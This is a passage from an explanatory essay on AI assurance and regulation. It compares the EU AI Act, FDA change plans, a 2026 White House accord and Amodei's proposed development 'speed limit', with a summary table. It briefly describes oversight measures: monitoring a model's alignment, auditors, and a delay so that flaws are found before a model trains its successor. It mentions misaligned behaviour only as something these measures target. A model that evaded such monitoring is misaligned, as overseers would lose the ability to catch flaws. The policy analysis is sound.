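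A plan can only cover changes that the company foresees. A complete redesign, like the one behind Epic's second sepsis model, would probably be too large for a plan to cover.

The EU AI Act does not require a new assessment when a system that continues to learn after sale changes in ways the company specified in its first assessment.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards for the most capable models:

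1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor that does the same.
4. A committee of independent board members that oversees the other three.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

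The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards. This could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but they need something definite to check against, as the loosely written requirements at Darlington showed. They also have no deadline for finishing.

Meanwhile, the companies can keep releasing models. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Its four layers cover dangerous abilities, misaligned behaviour and whether the controls work. They do not separately require explainability or require that users' trust match a model's reliability.

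### Amodei's plan and the objection to it

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the law to require more of this work in advance. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of development.

Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it and again when they begin using it internally. This is earlier than under the EU AI Act, which focuses on the point of sale. The government could block training, internal use or release.

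The speed limit would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait would give people time to find a flaw in the model before it could pass the flaw on to its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A wait does not guarantee that anyone will find the flaw, and it may slow development only modestly. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the idea but considers 60 to 90 days too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that a wait of that length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both estimates are highly uncertain.

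Lifland also points out that any rule that makes a model wait for proof of safety would be hard to apply, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes about whether a model has passed. A fixed wait avoids that judgement, and so does Lifland's preferred measure, a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. But neither requires a company to show that its model is safe.

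David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects that the plan is "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The term means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Sacks had already argued in September that developers were responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

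The objection has some force, because evaluators and audits would burden a small company more than Anthropic, which has an interest in how the law defines them. But the waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater abilities, so it would mainly slow the leading companies. Amodei also opposes using the law to weaken companies' liability for harm, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The objection concerns who would benefit from the rules, and the motive behind a rule does not determine whether it makes models safer.

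### How the texts compare

| | Must come before use | May follow | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | All the evidence required for the software's level | Changes, with new verification | Aviation authority |
| EASA's AI proposal (not yet in force) | Learning assurance, explainability and human factors, depending on the AI's role | Monitoring in service | Aviation authority |
| NIST framework | Nothing compulsory | Any of the work | The organisation itself |
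| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | Transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Monitoring, and compliance by older systems if their design changes significantly | An outside body for some products; regulators can order withdrawal |
| FDA clearance with a change plan | Clearance and an approved plan | Planned changes that pass the agreed tests | FDA |
| White House Accord | Nothing legally binding | Auditors' findings, with no deadline | The company |
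| Amodei's plan (proposal) | Risk assessment and outside testing | Use in building the next model, after 60 to 90 days | Government |

None of these texts requires developers to win users' trust before establishing that a system works. The EU AI Act and EASA's documents address trust mainly through measures to prevent people from relying too much on a system. They also treat explainability as a means to purposes such as proper use, oversight or investigation, so the amount required varies with the setting.

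The AI Act may eventually produce evidence about its effects as well as lawmakers' intentions. Researchers could compare stand-alone systems sold just before December 2, 2027 with similar ones sold just after, and count failures and complaints over the following years. But companies choose their launch dates, and those with the weakest evidence for their systems have the most to gain from selling early. A higher failure rate among the earlier systems might therefore reflect which companies chose to sell early as well as the requirements they skipped.
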